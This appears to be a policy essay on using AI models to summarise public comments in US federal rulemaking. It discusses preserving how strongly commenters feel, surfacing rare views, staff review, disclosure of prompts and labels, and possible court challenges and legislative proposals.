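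Recording how strongly people feel would require an extra label on every comment. People often disagree when they rate degrees, as they did about certainty in the study by Belem and colleagues, so a five-point scale of strength could be unreliable. Staff may find it easier to agree on broad categories of consequence, such as losing a business, losing some income and losing time. People who care strongly for moral or religious reasons but have nothing material to lose would need a separate category.

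A summary could list rare views in their own section, with the number of people who hold each one. US agencies have a legal reason to include such a list, because they must answer a significant point even if only one person makes it. Proportional selection, by contrast, can leave a small group with no space. Staff could find rare views by starting with the comments that least resemble anything in the draft summary and leaving out those that differ only in wording.

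### Giving a fringe view too much weight

A section for rare views can mislead readers in the opposite direction. If 95 people mildly support a rule (+1) and five strongly oppose it (−2), the mean is +0.85. Suppose a summary gives each side a paragraph without any figures. A reader who assumes an even split would put the mean at −0.5 and conclude that the public opposes the rule. This error is larger than any caused by the faulty summaries of the original hundred commenters.

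Putting the count in the same sentence as the view makes this less likely. Officials also need to treat facts and preferences differently. If one engineer warns that a valve will fail in cold weather, the agency should check the valve, even if nobody else mentioned it. If one person dislikes the colour of the valve, an official mostly needs to know how many people agree. A shopkeeper's warning that she will close is partly a factual claim, so an official can investigate it without pretending that it is common.

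Quotations preserve the commenters' own words, but they can distort proportions, because readers may remember one desperate letter better than a statistic. An agency could choose quotations at random from each level of strength of feeling and print the number of commenters at that level beside them. Each quotation should link to the full comment. Software can check that the quoted words appear in the original, which catches invented quotations but not misleading ones. For example, "I would have to close" might be an exact quotation from someone who went on to write "if the fee were ten times higher".

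### Having staff check the result

Staff can't reread every comment in a large docket, so they have to choose which ones to check. Najera and colleagues propose reading the comments on which several models disagree. This helps with ambiguous comments but can miss a desperate one whose stance is obvious. Jordan Ascher, in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, recommends giving one model the same task several times, or with slightly different instructions. Differences between the answers reveal uncertainty, and agreement justifies more confidence. But agreement is less reassuring about whether a summary preserves the strength of commenters' feelings, because a model may change "ruin" to "concern" every time.

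Random checks are a quick way to estimate common errors. If staff check 300 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all labels are wrong. But random checks are poor at finding rare opinions. If 40 of 100,000 commenters expect to lose their shops and staff read a random 1,000 comments, they have about a 67% chance (0.99<sup>40</sup>) of missing all 40. They would need to read about 7,200 comments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would find the shopkeepers faster by searching for people who gave a high rating or described a serious loss.

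The law does not require a person to read each of many identical or nearly identical comments, according to guidance from the Administrative Conference of the United States quoted by the text-analysis company Texifter. Agencies can sensibly skip identical copies of a form letter, but staff should still read what each person added to a copy, such as a sentence about a sick daughter.

### How well reviewers catch errors

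A person who checks a model's work may trust it too much, a tendency called automation bias. This may explain why people agreed more with the Department for Transport's tool when they started from its labels, and why human review did not restore the views missing from Canada's summary on education. But both cases have other possible explanations.

An agency could better test its reviewers by planting errors in a practice summary and counting how many they notice. For example, it could replace "40 shopkeepers expect to close" with "some shopkeepers have concerns." A reviewer who reads only the summary would have no reason to object, so the test would also show whether reviewers go back to the comments.

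Ascher recommends that agencies produce no more AI-generated text than their staff have time to review, and that senior staff check work that directly shapes a rule. He quotes Bridget Dooling, a law professor: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Reviewers should also see the prompts, since a leading instruction may explain a one-sided answer.

Skerry argues that thoroughly verifying the evidence for a rule, including searching for what the AI missed, would probably take longer than having experts assemble it themselves. That may be true of a complete check, but there are other standards. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise large numbers of comments. Cary Coglianese told a panel covered by Government Executive that these contractors once photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces.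 If officials previously relied on a contractor's summary, the fair comparison is between that summary and the model's, with the same time for checking each.

### Letting commenters correct the summary

Commenters can spot a weakened version of their own opinion faster than anyone else. An agency could publish a draft summary and send each commenter the labels assigned to their comment and the summary sentence meant to cover it. A shopkeeper who saw her letter labeled "concerns about cost" could reply that she expected to close her shop.

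The Habermas Machine experiments are somewhat encouraging because minorities had more influence on the group's statement after participants wrote critiques. However, those groups usually had five members, and everyone took part. In a national consultation, most replies to a draft would come from people with time, confidence or an organisation behind them, and they would have an interest in making their side sound as forceful as possible. Agencies could limit both problems by treating each correction as a reason to reread the original comment, not as another vote. A correction round would still add weeks to the process, and staff would have to answer the replies.

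### Publishing the tool, the prompts and the labels

Readers can judge a summary better if they know how the agency made it. A full disclosure would name the model and its version and include the prompts, the definitions of the labels, the labels on each comment and any changes staff made. Outsiders could use the labels to recount how many people opposed a rule, and the prompts to check whether the agency had told the model to record how strongly people felt. Canada published the responses to its AI consultation but not the prompts, which is partly why Mahajan could find missing opinions but not trace who or what had removed them.

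Published prompts can also reveal deliberate exclusion of comments. In 2025, DOGE staff had ChatGPT judge in fewer than 120 characters whether humanities grants fell under diversity programmes that officials wanted to cut. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned, on the panel that Government Executive covered, that officials could just as easily tell software to ignore comments that mention race or gender. He gave no example of an agency doing this. If one did, a published prompt would show the instruction, even though the summary might look ordinary.

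Disclosing labels can expose details about people's health or finances, so agencies would have to remove some labels. If campaigners know in advance that a prompt flags business closures, they can mention one in every letter. Agencies could avoid this by publishing the prompts after the comment period closes.

It is less clear how much agencies need to disclose about the model itself. Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue in the Yale Journal on Regulation that agencies and courts need at least some information about a model's training to judge whether improper factors influenced it. They see federal purchasing rules as a major obstacle, because the part that governs most AI bought from outside companies was not designed for this purpose. For preserving strength of opinion, test results would be more useful than training details, because an agency can measure whether a model softens comments without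 knowing why it does.

Current law requires much less than full disclosure. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to keep inventories of how they use AI, as Skerry explains, but the entries need not show what a model did with a particular comment. In the Yale Journal on Regulation in 2025, Ascher suggested that people could use their comments to ask how an agency is using AI on the rule. He acknowledged that the law may not require agencies to disclose every use. But agencies probably have to give a reasoned reply to comments that make legal and policy arguments for disclosure.

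### Court challenges to AI-assisted rules

No court appears to have decided whether an agency may rely on an AI summary of comments. Two lawsuits filed in October 2025 seek records rather than the reversal of a rule. Democracy Forward sued several agencies for information about SweetREX and the wider use of AI in deregulation. The National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Department of Education, which it believes used AI to review and answer comments. Skerry reported in May 2026 that the Democracy Forward case was unresolved.

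Former federal officials told Bloomberg in August 2026 that courts might overturn actions associated with AI, according to an extract published by SEJ. Speakers at a July 2025 event gave a similar warning about relying too heavily on the technology (Government Executive, 2025). Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* welcomes the use of AI to find outdated rules, but also warns that a court could strike down a final rule full of errors, even minor ones.

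One argument for a legal challenge is that courts expect agencies to connect their evidence to their decisions, but nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its answers. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute made this point on the panel in Government Executive. The argument is stronger against a model that chooses a policy than against one that sorts comments. A court can't see how a contractor reasons when sorting comments either, but in both cases it can compare the comments with the agency's replies. According to a Governing for Impact analysis cited by Skerry, an agency may have to explain in court how developers designed and adjusted the product, how staff prompted it, and how they checked its answers. The agency could do this much more easily if it had kept its prompts, labels and test results.

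Litigation would protect commenters' arguments better than it would protect the strength of their feelings. Suppose a shopkeeper expects a new rule to close her shop and asks for an exemption. She might have a case if a model left out her request and the agency never answered it. Her case would probably be much weaker if the agency answered the request but called the expected closure a "concern".

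### Proposals before Congress and the Administrative Conference

Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking but proposes safeguards in case agencies use it anyway. Skerry lists disclosure in plain language, testing before use, human verification, a complaints procedure and public reports that compare AI systems with human alternatives. The comparison reports could be especially useful for checking whether summaries preserve strength of opinion, but only if agencies measured it. If the reports covered only speed and accuracy, an agency could approve a tool that made every objection sound mild.

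The Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review Act, H.R. 67, would instead add AI to the tools agencies can use to assess mass comments, and let agency heads order a review of any existing regulation. Skerry described the bill as pending in May 2026. Public Citizen opposes it, mainly because it expects the reviews to weaken rules that protect the public.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) may offer a quicker route, although agencies can ignore its advice. Its 2021 guidance on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, included in *Adoption of Recommendations*, predates the widespread use of language models. On 26 October 2026, ACUS published a request for information on how agencies process comments, which Marcum and Paine encourage people to answer. The related project covers how agencies receive and analyse comments, prepare responses, use contractors,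 and buy and use AI tools, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Respondents could propose that agencies record how strongly commenters hold their views separately from the positions they take, and test whether summaries preserve that strength.
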